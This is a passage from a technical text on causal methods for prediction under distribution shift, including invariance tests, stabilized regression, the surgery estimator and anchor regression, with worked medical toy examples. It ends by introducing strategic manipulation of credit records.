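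There are several ways to run the test. For linear models with normally distributed noise, Pfister and colleagues suggest the Chow test, which fits a separate regression in each of two environments and checks whether the coefficients differ by more than chance would explain. For yes-or-no outcomes, Kühne and colleagues describe four tests. One fits a single model to the pooled data and compares its average error across environments. Another checks whether knowing Y as well as S helps predict which environment a case came from. It cannot help if Y has the same distribution given S in every environment.

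As noted earlier, the minimax theorem of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues does not help to choose among the sets that pass. Kühne and colleagues extend the theorem to classification and point out that the distributions it covers for a given set may include shifts that can never happen. The reason to choose the most predictive set is that, if the sets that pass are exactly the invariant ones and faithfulness holds, they include the stable blanket, and none of the others predicts better.

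### Effects that have not moved yet

X3 passed the test because both hospitals calibrated that meter in the same way, but the next hospital may not. Suppose the next hospital's X3 meter reads 10 too high and its X2 meter is correct. The average of X1 and X3 then has a risk of 25.5. An ordinary regression on the same training data has a lower risk, about 16.4, because it gives X3 a weight of 2/5 instead of 1/2. Dropping the effect that moved in training makes the model rely more on the others, which hurts prediction if one of those moves later.

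If neither meter had moved in training, all eight sets would have passed. The search would then have chosen the full set, which is the most predictive, and returned ordinary regression.

Pfister and colleagues state the condition that rules out such failures: if an intervention can change the outcome's relationship with a set of predictors, the average outcome given those predictors must differ between at least two of the training environments. Data from ten hospitals that all buy the X3 meter from one supplier provide no evidence about what happens under another supplier, however many patients the hospitals have. Kühne and colleagues describe the sets that these methods find as proxies for the stable blanket, because even unlimited training data do not guarantee finding the blanket itself.

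### Using unlabelled data from the new environment

Analysts often have some data from the new environment before they make predictions there. For example, a hospital that wants to predict diabetes already has its patients' other records. Magliacane and colleagues study the case where only the outcome is missing from the new environment's data.

In the toy model, suppose the new hospital records diet scores and both meter readings but has no laboratory measurements of blood sugar. If X2 − X1 averages 2 there and X3 − X1 still averages 0, as in training, then the X2 meter has shifted and blood sugar has not. A change in Y would also have moved X3, unless the X3 meter had shifted by the same amount in the opposite direction. Magliacane and colleagues give a general version of this check. If some effect of the outcome is independent of the environment, given variables that are not effects of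 the outcome, then the environment does not act directly on the outcome.

If both differences average 2, either both meters read 2 too high or blood sugar is 2 higher than the diet scores predict, and we can't tell which from the data. Magliacane and colleagues assume that the new environment has no direct effect on the outcome, so they would conclude that the meters have shifted and predict from X1 alone. If Y has shifted instead, X1 alone has a risk of 5, compared with 1.5 for X1 and X3.

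Their other assumptions are weaker. None of the measured variables may influence which environment a case belongs to, and no hidden variable may influence both the environment and a measured variable. The data must be faithful to the graph. Any conditional independence that involves the outcome and holds in training must also hold in the new environment, so links may disappear there but new ones may not appear.

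The method does not require the graph, because patterns of independence can reveal enough of it. Recall the mice with three measurements, A, B and C, where A influences B, and B influences C. A drug changes A and C, and the task is to predict B in treated mice. Suppose that the training data come from several laboratories and contain three patterns:

- B differs between laboratories.
- Among mice with the same A, B does not differ between laboratories.
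- Among mice with the same B, C does not differ between laboratories.

The laboratory must then influence B through A. No hidden variable can influence both A and B, because A would then be a collider, and conditioning on it would link B to the laboratory. By the same reasoning, C cannot influence B or share a hidden cause with it. By assumption, the drug has no direct effect on B, so it can affect B only through A. A is therefore a separating set, even though no treated mouse has a recorded value of B.

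The pair A and C would also have passed an invariance test on the training data, because the laboratories do not differ in how B relates to the two. The pair predicts better than A alone, so the basic procedure would choose it and fail on treated mice. If treated and untreated mice with the same A have different values of C in the unlabelled data, the drug must act on C directly, which rules out the pair. If they have the same values, the pair is safe.

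Magliacane and colleagues automate this reasoning. They rank all sets of predictors by how well a random forest (an average of many decision trees) predicts the outcome from them in the training data. Starting with the best set, they use an automated theorem prover to check whether the assumptions and the observed independences imply that the set separates the environment from the outcome. They use the first set that passes this check with positive confidence. If no set passes, they make no prediction.

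### The error in the new environment

Magliacane and colleagues split the gap between a predictor and the best possible one in the new environment into two parts. Write Ŷ⁰ for the best rule in training, Ŷ¹ for the best rule in the new environment, and a subscript for the predictors that the rule uses:

Ŷ¹_all − Ŷ⁰_S = (Ŷ¹_S − Ŷ⁰_S) + (Ŷ¹_all − Ŷ¹_S).

The first bracket is the *transfer bias*, which comes from using an outdated rule. The second is the *incomplete information bias*, which comes from leaving predictors out. In the toy model, the full set has only transfer bias, with an average square of c²/9 for a shift of size c. X1 with X3 has only incomplete information bias, with an average square of 1/6. These averages are equal when c² is 1.5, the threshold calculated earlier. A separating set has no transfer bias, but its incomplete information bias may be large, and one cannot compare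 the two biases using the training data alone.

Magliacane and colleagues say that, given enough data, the risk of predicting from a separating set is the same in the new environment as in training. The analyst would then know the size of the error in advance, and that the best possible predictor's error is no larger. But even an invariant rule's risk can change when the distribution of its predictors changes. If half of the people with little schooling have diabetes and 10% of the others do, the risk of predicting from schooling is 0.12 in a population where 20% have little schooling, and 0.22 where 80% do. Unlabelled data solve this problem too, since the analyst can see how many people in the new population have little schooling and calculate the 0.22.

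The experiments support the method only when shifts are large. Magliacane and colleagues simulated 200 linear models with three variables, some with hidden causes. With 1,000 cases per environment and strong interventions, the method gave an answer for 121 of the 200 models, and its errors were lower than those of ordinary feature selection. This advantage grew as the interventions became stronger. When the interventions were weak, the method did worse than ordinary selection, which would be expected if it discards useful predictors to avoid a shift that has little effect. With 100 cases per environment, its accuracy was low.

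Another test used blood measurements from 441 ordinary mice and about 10 mice for each of 13 gene knockouts to build 1,000 small tasks, each with three variables and two knockouts. The method abstained in 170 tasks and performed about as well as ordinary selection in the other 830. About ten mice per knockout are too few for reliable independence tests, so this result neither confirms nor refutes the theory.

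### Too many sets to test

A set of d predictors has 2^d subsets, which is about 1,000 for 10 predictors and more than a billion for 30. Pfister and colleagues consider an exhaustive search infeasible beyond about 15 variables. The theorem prover handled only about seven variables on a laptop in 2018.

One solution is to screen the predictors first and search only among those that remain. An analyst who keeps the predictors most correlated with diabetes will drop family history of heart disease, because it is unrelated to diabetes. But heart disease may be a stable predictor only in combination with family history. With enough data, a penalised regression on all the variables together avoids this mistake, because family history improves a prediction that already uses heart disease.

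Javidian, Pandey and Jamshidi (2021), in *Scalable Causal Domain Adaptation*, search for separating sets only within the outcome's Markov blanket. They prove that this is enough to find the best separating sets, even with hidden common causes, and note that many Markov blankets in practice have at most 10 variables. Standard algorithms can find the blanket without testing every set. If the blanket contains no variable that identifies the environment, the method uses the whole blanket. Otherwise it tests every subset of the blanket and ranks the passing subsets by prediction error in training. The method is faster than the theorem prover, but it assumes that independences found in training also hold in the new environment, so it can still choose an unstable set if an effect changes only after training.

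Javidian and colleagues train a model of diabetes on patients under 50 and test it on older patients. Using four symptoms gives a mean squared error of 0.29 in the older group, while using only delayed healing and partial paresis (muscle weakness) gives 0.221. They explain this with a graph in which those two symptoms are causes of diabetes and the other two, blurred vision and weakness, are effects. But slow healing is usually a result of diabetes, and the graph has no direct arrow from age to diabetes, which is hard to believe. The two-symptom model is also only slightly better than always predicting 1/2, which would give an error of 0.25. Dropping blurred vision and weakness helped here, but perhaps not because they are effects of diabetes.

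### Averaging over the sets that pass

A search for a single best set may depend on one borderline test result. *Stabilized regression*, the method of Pfister and colleagues, reduces this risk by averaging the predictions of many sets:

1. For each set of predictors, or for a random sample of the sets, fit a regression to the pooled data.
2. Give the set a *stability score*, the p-value of a test for whether the regression is the same in every environment. Discard the set if the score is below a cutoff, usually between 0.01 and 0.1.
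3. Give each remaining set a *prediction score*, such as its mean squared error with a minus sign in front.
4. Take the best-scoring set and recompute its score on many random resamples of the data. The 1% quantile of these scores is the cutoff for prediction, so a set survives if it is about as good as the best one, allowing for chance.
5. Average the predictions of the surviving sets with equal weights.

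Stabilized regression still predicted well in the simulated linear models where anchor regression failed. It also did better than instrumental-variable regression, which aims for the same predictor but estimates it in one step. The difference between those two methods was larger in a second simulation with 1,000 predictors and only 500 training cases, where a penalised regression first reduced the predictors to 10. In both simulations, the test shifts act on the same variables as the training shifts, which suits the method.

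Pfister and colleagues designed the method to study what genes do. Their data are protein levels for 3,939 genes in 315 liver samples from mice of 57 inbred strains, some on a low-fat diet and others on a high-fat one. They used the protein level of Hmgcs1, a gene involved in making cholesterol, as the outcome and the two diets as environments. They kept the 50 genes most correlated with the outcome and sampled 5,000 of the roughly 18 million possible sets of up to six of them.

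Pfister and colleagues ran the method with and without the stability cutoff, repeating both versions on random parts of the data to see which genes came up consistently. Genes that appeared only with the cutoff have a stable but perhaps weaker relationship with Hmgcs1. Genes that appeared only without it predict Hmgcs1 well on at least one diet, but the relationship changes with diet. Of the 19 genes labelled in their plot, 10 belong to the known cholesterol pathway, 3 belong to neighbouring pathways, 3 have a plausible connection, and 3 have no clear one.

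They then repeated the exercise for seven known pathways, checking how many of each pathway's genes each method recovered. Stabilized regression did at least as well as the alternatives in most cases, and was clearly better for the genes of the ribosome (the part of a cell that builds proteins). On protein data, ranking genes by correlation alone often did very well too. These comparisons don't test prediction in a new environment, because there were only two diets and both were in the training data.

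Kühne and colleagues extended the method to classification in 2026. Their version, stabilized classification, replaces squared error with log loss and uses tests suited to yes-or-no outcomes. In their light-tunnel experiment, it used data from three environments to find the set of predictors implied by the graph with a hidden common cause.

### Weak tests

An invariance test with too little data can miss instability, so a p-value above the cutoff does not show that a set is invariant. Suppose the X2 meter reads 0.25 too high in one training hospital and 0.25 too low in the other, and each hospital has 20 patients. A test at the 5% level detects that the full set is unstable only about 15% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 200 patients per hospital. The full set also has the lowest training risk of any set, about 0.34, so the search will probably choose it if the test misses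 the instability. Its risk in a new hospital with a shift of 10 is about 10.6. Choosing the most predictive set among those that pass therefore tends to select unstable sets that the test missed.

Raising the cutoff rejects more unstable sets but also more stable ones. With 20 patients per hospital, rejecting the full set 80% of the time would take a cutoff of about 0.7, which would also reject about 70% of the truly invariant sets. Averaging reduces the damage from a single mistake, but an effect that passes the test in one set is likely to pass in others too.

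Large samples create the opposite problem, because trivial differences then become significant, as may have happened in Nastl and Hardt's search for invariant sets.

*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2020) also proves that, at any sample size, no conditional independence test for continuous variables works without further assumptions. If a test wrongly reports a dependence at most 5% of the time, whatever the distribution, then it also detects any real dependence at most 5% of the time. For example, the tenth decimal place of each patient's diet score could encode the hospital. The hospital would then add no information about blood sugar once we know the score, because the score determines the hospital. No realistic sample could distinguish this case from one in which the hospital does matter.

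Analysts must therefore assume something about the shape of the relationships, and their choice affects which shifts they can detect. The Chow test assumes that the relationships are linear with normal noise. The generalised covariance measure, which Kühne and colleagues include among their tests, predicts the outcome and the environment from S and checks whether the two sets of errors are correlated, so it can miss a shift that raises the outcome for some patients and lowers it equally for others.

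### Learning an invariant function instead

The methods so far choose a set of predictors. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues expected that some combinations of predictors would be invariant even when no useful set is, and the difference Z3 − Z2 in the example with hidden causes was one such combination. *Invariant risk minimization*, which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed in 2019, tries to learn these combinations directly. It looks for a transformation Φ of the predictors and a rule w that turns Φ(X) into a prediction. The rule must be the best one for Φ(X) in every training environment at once:

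minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), where w must minimise Rₑ(w∘Φ) for each training environment e.

This requirement can be weaker than invariance in the sense used so far. Kühne and colleagues show this with a yes-or-no outcome that has one cause and one effect. The cause predicts the outcome correctly 75% of the time in every environment. The effect is a copy of the outcome with error rates of 10%, 20% and 30% in the three training environments. Predicting that the outcome equals the effect is the best way to use the effect in all three, so this rule meets the requirement if the loss counts wrong answers. It is right 80% of the time on average in training, so it looks better than the cause. In a new environment with an error rate of 80%, it is right only 20% of the time.

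The problem in this example comes from the loss, which scores only yes-or-no answers. When the effect is present, the probability of the outcome is 0.79, 0.68 and 0.61 in the three training environments. These are all above one half, so the best answer is yes in each environment, even though the probability changes. Kühne and colleagues point out that with a loss that scores the probabilities, such as squared error, invariant risk minimization would reject the effect and could still find the cause.

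Their other example does not depend on the loss. Here is a version with a blood-sugar meter that drifts by an amount δ in each hospital. The meter takes a reading M from the patient and a reading Q from a control sample:

- M = δ + Y + ε1
- Q = δ + ε2

Y is the patient's deviation from average blood sugar, and Y and the noise terms are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. M is a shifting effect, so the stable blanket is empty and its predictor is always 0, which gives a risk of 1. But the drift cancels in M − Q, which equals Y + ε1 − ε2, and predicting (M − Q)/3 gives a risk of 2/3 in every training hospital. The predictions and their errors have the same distributions across these hospitals, and so does Y among patients with the same prediction. Every check the analyst can run on the training data supports using this predictor.

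In a new hospital, the patient readings may become pure noise while the control readings still drift by δ. The risk of (M − Q)/3 is then 1 + (2 + δ²)/9, which is 1.22 without drift and 2.22 for a drift of 3, both worse than always predicting 0. Under a milder change, where the hospital uses separate devices for patients and controls, (M − Q)/3 is still worse than always predicting 0 if the two drifts differ by more than about 1.73.

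The learned function relies on the two readings shifting together, a more specific assumption than a mechanism staying fixed. A method that selects sets excludes M once the data include meter drift, so it remains safe if the two readings later shift separately. Kühne and colleagues also prefer sets because auditors can check which variables a model uses and nobody has to measure the others after deployment. But they accept that learning a function can be better when the possible interventions belong to a known class. If one device always takes both readings and never fails in another way, the constant prediction gives up a third of the achievable accuracy with no benefit.

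## Whether a shifting effect still holds usable information

The stable blanket leaves out every shifting effect and everything downstream of one. This can discard useful information, because a shift in how a variable arises need not make that variable, or the variables it influences, useless for prediction. Researchers have found several ways to recover some of this information, but all of them require extra knowledge, such as how a downstream variable responds to the shifting one, how large future shifts will be, or what unlabelled data from the new environment look like.

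### An effect downstream of a shifting one

Suppose that half of the patients at every clinic have an infection, and that clinics differ in which patients they give an antibiotic, so the antibiotic is a shifting effect of the infection. A test for the infection is always right for patients not taking the antibiotic. For patients taking it, the test is wrong with probability p, which is below one half and the same at every clinic. This is a medical version of an example by Kühne and colleagues.

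The test is downstream of the antibiotic, so it is a forbidden descendant. The stable blanket is empty, and its predictor gives every patient a 50% chance of infection, with a Brier score of 1/4. A predictor that uses both the test and the antibiotic can do better. For patients not on the antibiotic, it predicts a 100% chance of infection after a positive test and 0% after a negative one, and it makes no errors. For patients on the antibiotic, it predicts 1 − p after a positive test and p after a negative one, and its average squared error is p(1 − p). With p = 10%, its risk can't exceed 0.09 at any clinic, however the doctors there prescribe.

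This predictor uses the antibiotic only to judge how far to trust the test. An ordinary model also uses the prescription as evidence about whether the patient is infected. Suppose it is trained on data from a clinic where 90% of infected patients and 10% of the others take the antibiotic. For a patient there who takes the antibiotic and tests negative, it correctly predicts a 50% chance of infection. At a clinic that gives the antibiotic to everybody, the correct figure is 10%.

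The example is consistent with the theorem that the stable blanket is the best worst-case choice. One version of that theorem requires every child of the outcome downstream of a shifting effect to be a shifting effect itself, and the test is such a child but not a shifting effect. Proposition 14 of Kühne and colleagues shows that the guarantee needs this condition. For every graph that violates it, they construct a regression model in which some other predictor has a lower risk than the stable blanket in every environment, even though the shifting effects can become pure noise.

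The construction subtracts the shifting effect's contribution. Suppose the toy model lacks the reliable meter X3, and nurses set a later insulin dose D from both the X2 reading and the patient's symptoms, so that D = Y + X2 + ε, where ε has variance 1. The stable blanket is X1 alone, with a risk of 1. But D − X2 = Y + ε, which is as good as a reliable meter, and the average of X1 and D − X2 has a risk of 1/2 for any calibration error c. Ordinary regression on training data without shifts instead predicts (X1 + D)/3, which has a risk of 1/3 + c²/9. The calibration error affects this prediction through D, even though X2 gets no weight.

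The stable blanket can still be optimal when the condition is violated. Kühne and colleagues point out that every graph has models in which it is, for example models where the parents determine the outcome exactly. The graph alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a violation makes the stable blanket suboptimal.

In both examples, the analyst has to measure the shifting variable and know how the downstream effect responds to it. If clinics buy their infection tests from different suppliers, the environment acts on the test directly, and the bound of p(1 − p) no longer holds.

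### Predicting as if someone had set the shifting variable

The infection predictor is an example of a general method called the *surgery estimator*, which Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018) proposed in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*. This method predicts the outcome as if an outside decision, unrelated to the patient, had set each shifting variable to its actual value. Setting a variable A in this way is usually written do(A).

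Their example is diagnosing lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which is not in the records, raises the risk of both cancer and heart disease, so doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers, and hospitals differ in how often they do so. The only separating set is the empty one, because conditioning on either aspirin or chest pain opens a path from the hospital through aspirin and smoking to cancer. The surgery estimator deletes the rule for prescribing aspirin and keeps the rest:

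P(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)) ∝ P(cancer) × P(pain | cancer, aspirin).

Suppose that 20% of patients have lung cancer. Without aspirin, 80% of patients with cancer and 20% of the others have chest pain, and aspirin halves both figures. In the training hospital, 60% of patients with cancer and 20% of the others take aspirin. The two methods then predict these chances of cancer:

| Patient | Ordinary model | Surgery estimator |
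|---|---|---|
| pain, aspirin | 75% | 50% |
| pain, no aspirin | 33% | 50% |
| no pain, aspirin | 33% | 14% |
| no pain, no aspirin | 3% | 6% |

The ordinary model treats aspirin as a sign of smoking, and so of cancer. In the surgery estimator, aspirin matters only because it makes the absence of pain less reassuring. In the training hospital, the ordinary model has a Brier score of 0.118 and the surgery estimator 0.136, while predicting a 20% risk of cancer for everyone scores 0.160. In a hospital with the opposite habit, where 20% of patients with cancer and 60% of the others take aspirin, the ordinary model's score worsens to 0.181 and the surgery estimator's improves to 0.120.

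The method requires a causal graph that includes hidden common causes and marks every variable whose mechanism may change. For each subset of the unmarked predictors, a standard procedure, the *ID algorithm*, determines whether the training data are enough to calculate the prediction under do(). Subbaswamy and colleagues keep the subsets that pass and choose the one with the lowest loss on held-out training data. They prove that the search returns only stable predictors, and that it fails only if no stable predictor of this kind exists. The method works for every problem that has a separating set, and for some that don't.

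The estimator can be used even when the outcome's own mechanism changes, in which case no separating set exists. In the cancer example, it would drop P(cancer) and use only how pain depends on cancer and aspirin. This amounts to assuming a 50% cancer rate, so its predictions are stable but may be very inaccurate.

The method can fail when a hidden cause affects both the treatment and the symptom used for prediction. If smoking also causes chest pain directly, then patients on aspirin differ from the rest in a way that affects their pain, and this difference cannot be separated from the drug's effect using the data. The method can then predict only the base rate of cancer. An error in the graph is worse, because the ID algorithm then approves a wrong formula.

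### Choosing a predictor by its training loss

A stable predictor uses the same rule in every environment, but its risk can still change. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that their stable predictor has the lowest worst-case risk when it reduces to an ordinary invariant set of predictors or when it does not depend on the values of the shifting variables. Neither condition holds for lung cancer, where the prediction depends on aspirin. Kühne and colleagues give a small example of what can go wrong in such cases.

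Let Y be the change in a patient's condition, which is −1 (worse), 0 (the same) or 1 (better) with equal probability. A doctor may order a scan, and hospitals differ in whom they scan. The scan result is 0 for patients who got worse and 1 for the others. If a patient wasn't scanned, the database contains a random 0 or 1. In the training data, doctors scan three quarters of the patients whose condition changed and one quarter of the rest.

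The stable blanket is empty and predicts 0 for everybody. The surgery estimator also predicts 0 if there was no scan. After a scan, it predicts −1 if the result is 0 and 1/2 if the result is 1, since that patient is equally likely to be the same or better. The mean squared errors are:

| Whom the hospital scans | Surgery estimator | Always predicting 0 |
|---|---|---|
| mostly patients who have changed (training) | 1/4 | 2/3 |
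| only patients who have not changed | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| nobody | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The search selects the surgery estimator because its training loss is lower, even though its worst-case loss is higher. In the second hospital, every scan result is 1 and every scanned patient is unchanged, so predicting 1/2 adds an error that predicting 0 avoids.

The surgery estimator's error is 5/12 lower than the constant's in the training hospital and 1/12 higher in the second, so it is better on average unless hospitals of the second kind are more than five times as common as those of the first. Someone who cares only about the worst case could also have spotted the problem in advance. The error for each kind of patient depends only on whether a scan took place, so the worst scanning policy is to scan a patient exactly when that increases the error, which gives an error of 3/4. Selecting candidates by this worst-case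 error instead of training loss would have favoured the constant.

The search over all subsets is also slow when there are many predictors. Kühne and colleagues report that Lee, Rahman and Kocaoglu (2023) replaced it with a polynomial-time greedy algorithm but did not prove that the predictor it returns is worst-case optimal.

### Shifts of limited size

The surgery estimator discards whatever a shifting variable says directly about the outcome, since its mechanism might change in any way. If shifts have a limited size, the variable deserves some weight. Anchor regression finds that weight for linear models. Write r = Y − b·X for the prediction error and r_E for its average within an environment. Anchor regression chooses the weights b that minimise

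𝔼[(r − r_E)²] + γ 𝔼[r_E²].

The analyst chooses γ. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this objective equals the highest expected squared error over shifts that point in the same directions as those in training and whose average square is at most γ times as large. The method is ordinary least squares when γ = 1 and ignores differences between environments when γ = 0.

For the toy model with all three variables X1, X2 and X3, suppose the shifts of the X2 meter have an average square of 1 in training. The weight on X2 is then 1/(3 + 2γ), and the guarantee covers shifts up to √γ:

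| γ | Weight on X2 | Largest shift covered | Highest risk within that range | Risk at a shift of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/5 | 1 | 0.400 | 4.36 |
| 5 | 1/13 | 2.2 | 0.462 | 1.02 |
| 25 | 1/53 | 5 | 0.491 | 0.52 |

Keeping X2 soon brings little benefit because the stable blanket has a risk of only 0.5. That risk is low partly because X1 and X3 are good predictors here. Without X3, the stable blanket has a risk of 1, while the same method with γ = 5 guarantees a risk of at most 0.86.

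Shen and colleagues minimise a related quantity. They choose one reference environment, such as untreated patients, and write R₀ for the risk there. Their objective is

R₀(b) + γ Σₑ ωₑ [Rₑ(b) − R₀(b)],

where the weights ωₑ add up to 1. The parameter γ again says how much to magnify the differences between environments. But these are now differences in the whole risk, which is why the method can also learn from changes in noise.

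Both methods work without a causal graph, and they do not always favor the causes of the outcome. According to *Distributional Anchor Regression* (2021), the environment may act directly on the outcome, as long as nothing else in the graph influences the environment. The causal weights may then be impossible to learn, but according to *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020), anchor regression still protects against shifts like those in training. Suppose the environment in the toy model adds a number d, with an average square of 1, to Y itself, and the analyst uses only X1 and X3. Anchor regression gives X3 a weight of (1 + γ)/(2 + γ), which is 2/3 for ordinary regression (γ = 1) and 6/7 for γ = 5. For very large γ, it uses X3 alone, and the risk of that predictor does not depend on d, as noted earlier.

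Since the analyst has to guess γ, Subbaswamy and colleagues reject such methods for safety-critical uses, where a shift may be larger than expected. Yet anchor regression did fairly well in their own comparison. They predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, training on three seasons and testing on the fourth, in each of two years. Averaged over the eight tests, the mean squared error was 33.5 for anchor regression, 33.9 for ordinary least squares, 34.7 for the surgery estimator and 38.3 for a search for an invariant set. The surgery estimator had the lowest error in three of the eight tests and the highest in two others. Weather is a cause of rentals, so the tests measure how the methods handle ordinary seasonal change, not shifting effects.

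### When every variable is an effect

When a model recognises an object in a photograph, every feature is an effect of the outcome, so the invariant set of causes is empty. The usual remedy is to look for features whose distribution given the outcome, P(X | Y), is the same in every environment. The invariance used so far instead fixes the distribution of the outcome given the features, P(Y | X). Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)*, stress that an invariant P(X | Y) does not imply an invariant P(Y | X).

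Even when an outcome produces an effect at the same rate everywhere, the chance of the outcome given the effect depends on how common the outcome is. Suppose that a symptom affects 80% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it, everywhere. Where 10% of people have the disease, a person with the symptom has a 47% chance of having it. Where 30% do, the chance is 77%.

An analyst who knows how common the disease is in the new place can easily adapt a model to it. For a patient with the symptom, the new odds of disease are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the new base odds to the old. Here that ratio is 3.9, which raises the probability of disease from 47% to 77%. The analyst can estimate the disease's frequency from unlabelled data. If 31% of the new patients have the symptom, the share with the disease is (0.31 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 30%. This calculation fails if the symptom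 has become more or less common among sick or healthy people. If 10% of patients still have the disease but the symptom now affects 20% of healthy people instead of 10%, 26% of patients have the symptom, and the formula gives a disease frequency of 23%.

Jiang and Veitch extend this approach to cases where the analyst does not know which features are stable. They assume that environments differ only in the distribution of a hidden cause, which influences both the outcome and another factor that also affects the features. For a photograph of an animal, the other factor might be the background, and the hidden cause might be the region where it was taken. Some parts of the image have nothing to do with the background, and a predictor that uses only those parts is *counterfactually invariant*, meaning its prediction would be the same if the background had been different. Jiang and Veitch cite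 a theorem by Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) that, if the frequency of the outcome is fixed, the best such predictor in one environment is the best in all of them.

Jiang and Veitch's graph implies that the stable and unstable parts of the image are independent among cases with the same outcome. To find the stable parts without knowing what the other factor is, they train two sets of features under a penalty for violating this independence. One set feeds a predictor shared by all environments, and the other feeds a correction that differs between environments. In a new environment, a few labelled cases are enough to learn a new correction.

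They tested this on the coloured digits described earlier, with the colour matching the label in 95% and 70% of cases in training and 10% in the test. Their shared predictor was right 70% of the time in the test, against 28% for ordinary training. After learning from ten labelled test images, it was right 85% of the time, because the reversed colour had become useful again.

The right split must satisfy the independence penalty, but a wrong split can satisfy it too, so training can find the wrong one. Salaudeen and Koyejo describe a related failure of their own method, which tries to separate causes from effects. If the effects alone give the same predictions in every training environment, as they would if the frequency of the outcome never varied there, the method cannot tell which of its two sets of features contains the causes and which contains the effects. The assumed graph can also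 be wrong. In a simulation where the stable feature causes the outcome and also influences the unstable feature, *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) reports 44% accuracy for Jiang and Veitch's method, compared with 75% for the stable feature alone.

Behnam and Wang (2025), in *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning*, more directly require the distribution of features given the outcome to stay the same across environments. They learn features in two stages and penalise the second stage if its average, among cases with the same outcome, differs between environments. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images used to test tumour detection at a new hospital, they report 84% accuracy, against 66% for the best competing method. This gap is hard to interpret because Jiang and Veitch reported 78% for their own method on the same collection and 71% for ordinary training,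 both above Behnam and Wang's best competitor, while *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* found that all methods did about equally well once properly tuned.

### Relearning a shifting effect without labels

Labelled cases from the new environment are often unavailable, since the outcome may take years to appear. In the toy model, the analyst can correct for the shift without them, and X2 does harm only if the model keeps using it in the old way. At a new hospital where the X2 meter is off by c, the X2 reading exceeds the mean of X1 and X3 by c on average. Subtracting this difference from X2 removes the shift, and the full model's risk returns to 1/3 for any c. Records from 20 patients are enough to bring the risk within 0.01 of 1/3. If the link between Y and X2 has instead changed in strength, or even reversed, the analyst can work out its new strength from the covariance between X1 and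 X2.

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* proves a version of this for yes-or-no outcomes. Its method has three steps:

1. Use the stable predictor to give each unlabelled case in the new environment a guessed answer, called a *pseudo-label*.
2. Train a second model to predict the pseudo-labels from the shifting effect alone, and correct its output for the mistakes in the pseudo-labels.
3. Combine the two models.

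The second model must not see the stable features, because they already predict the pseudo-labels perfectly and would leave it nothing to learn.

For the correction, let q be the share of cases with a given value of the shifting effect whose pseudo-label is yes. Let a₁ and a₀ be the accuracy of the pseudo-labels among true yes cases and true no cases. If the pseudo-labels are equally accurate for every value of the shifting effect, then q = a₁P + (1 − a₀)(1 − P), where P is the true probability of yes. Solving for P gives

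P = (q + a₀ − 1) / (a₀ + a₁ − 1).

Suppose that the shape of a digit predicts its label with 75% accuracy, and that in the new environment 30% of the red digits have the pseudo-label yes. The share of red digits whose true label is yes is then P = (0.30 + 0.75 − 1)/0.5 = 10%. If the reverse holds for the other colour, colour predicts the label with 90% accuracy, even though the colour model learned from pseudo-labels that were wrong a quarter of the time. The two predictions can be combined by multiplying their odds of yes and dividing by the overall odds, which are 1 here. A red digit whose shape suggests yes then has odds of 3 × 1/9 = 1/3, or a 25% chance of being a yes.

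The experiments on coloured digits came close to this ideal. Accuracy in the test environment was 28% with ordinary training, 71% with the stable predictor alone, and 88% after relearning colour without labels. A model that learned from labelled test data reached 90%. The gains were smaller on pictures of the same kinds of objects in four styles, where the model learns from three styles and is tested on the fourth. Relearning added 2 to 3 percentage points for each test style.

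Three of the proof's four conditions are about the stable predictor. It must have the same relationship to the outcome in the new environment, and it must carry some information there. A weak predictor makes the correction fragile. If the pseudo-labels are right 55% of the time, the denominator is 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in q becomes an error of ten in P. The predictor must also be *calibrated*, meaning that 75% of the cases it gives a 75% chance are positive, because the method can estimate a₀ and a₁ only from the predictor's own probabilities.

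The last condition is that the stable features and the shifting effect are independent among cases with the same outcome. In the extreme case where the shifting effect is an exact copy of the digit's shape, the pseudo-label is yes for every case with one value of the effect. The formula gives P = 1.5, which the method cuts to 1. The method then gives every case a probability of 0 or 1 and is wrong a quarter of the time, so its Brier score is 0.25, compared with 0.19 for the stable predictor alone. In medicine, disease severity could cause a similar problem, because severe cases show more of every symptom. Milder violations may be harmless. The independence condition also fails in the simulation where Jiang and Veitch's method fell to 44%, yet relearning raised accuracy from 75% to 89%.

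A change in the outcome's frequency is more likely to cause problems when the stable features are effects of the outcome. For example, the symptom affects 80% of people with the disease and 10% of the others. If a model using it is trained where 10% of people have the disease, its predicted probabilities average 16% in a hospital where 30% do. The method then starts from the wrong frequency and the wrong accuracies, and both errors affect how it uses the shifting effect. The analyst has to correct the stable predictor for the new frequency first, which requires assuming that the symptom's rates among people with and without the disease have not changed.

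## When the people predicted can change the effects

The new environments considered so far do not depend on which model the analyst deploys. But deploying a model can also cause a shift, because people who know how it uses their data may change that data. Suppose a life insurer predicts diabetes from medical records. An applicant can avoid having their blood pressure measured, so that no diagnosis of high blood pressure appears. This can lower their predicted risk of diabetes without changing their actual risk.

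### Bought credit histories and stuffed keywords

US credit scores predict whether people will repay their debts from the record of their accounts. The record includes credit cards on which the person is only an *authorized user*, someone who may use another person's card without being liable for the debt. Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010), in *Credit Where None is Due?*, explain why the scores count these cards. Federal rules require lenders to consider accounts that an applicant shares with a spouse, but the records don't show which authorized users are spouses, so scoring models traditionally treated all such accounts like the person's own. In 2007, companies began to exploit this by charging customers $1,000 to $2,000 to join a stranger's account, whose whole history then appeared on the customer's record. The customer received neither a card nor the account number, and the stranger earned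 about $200 a month.

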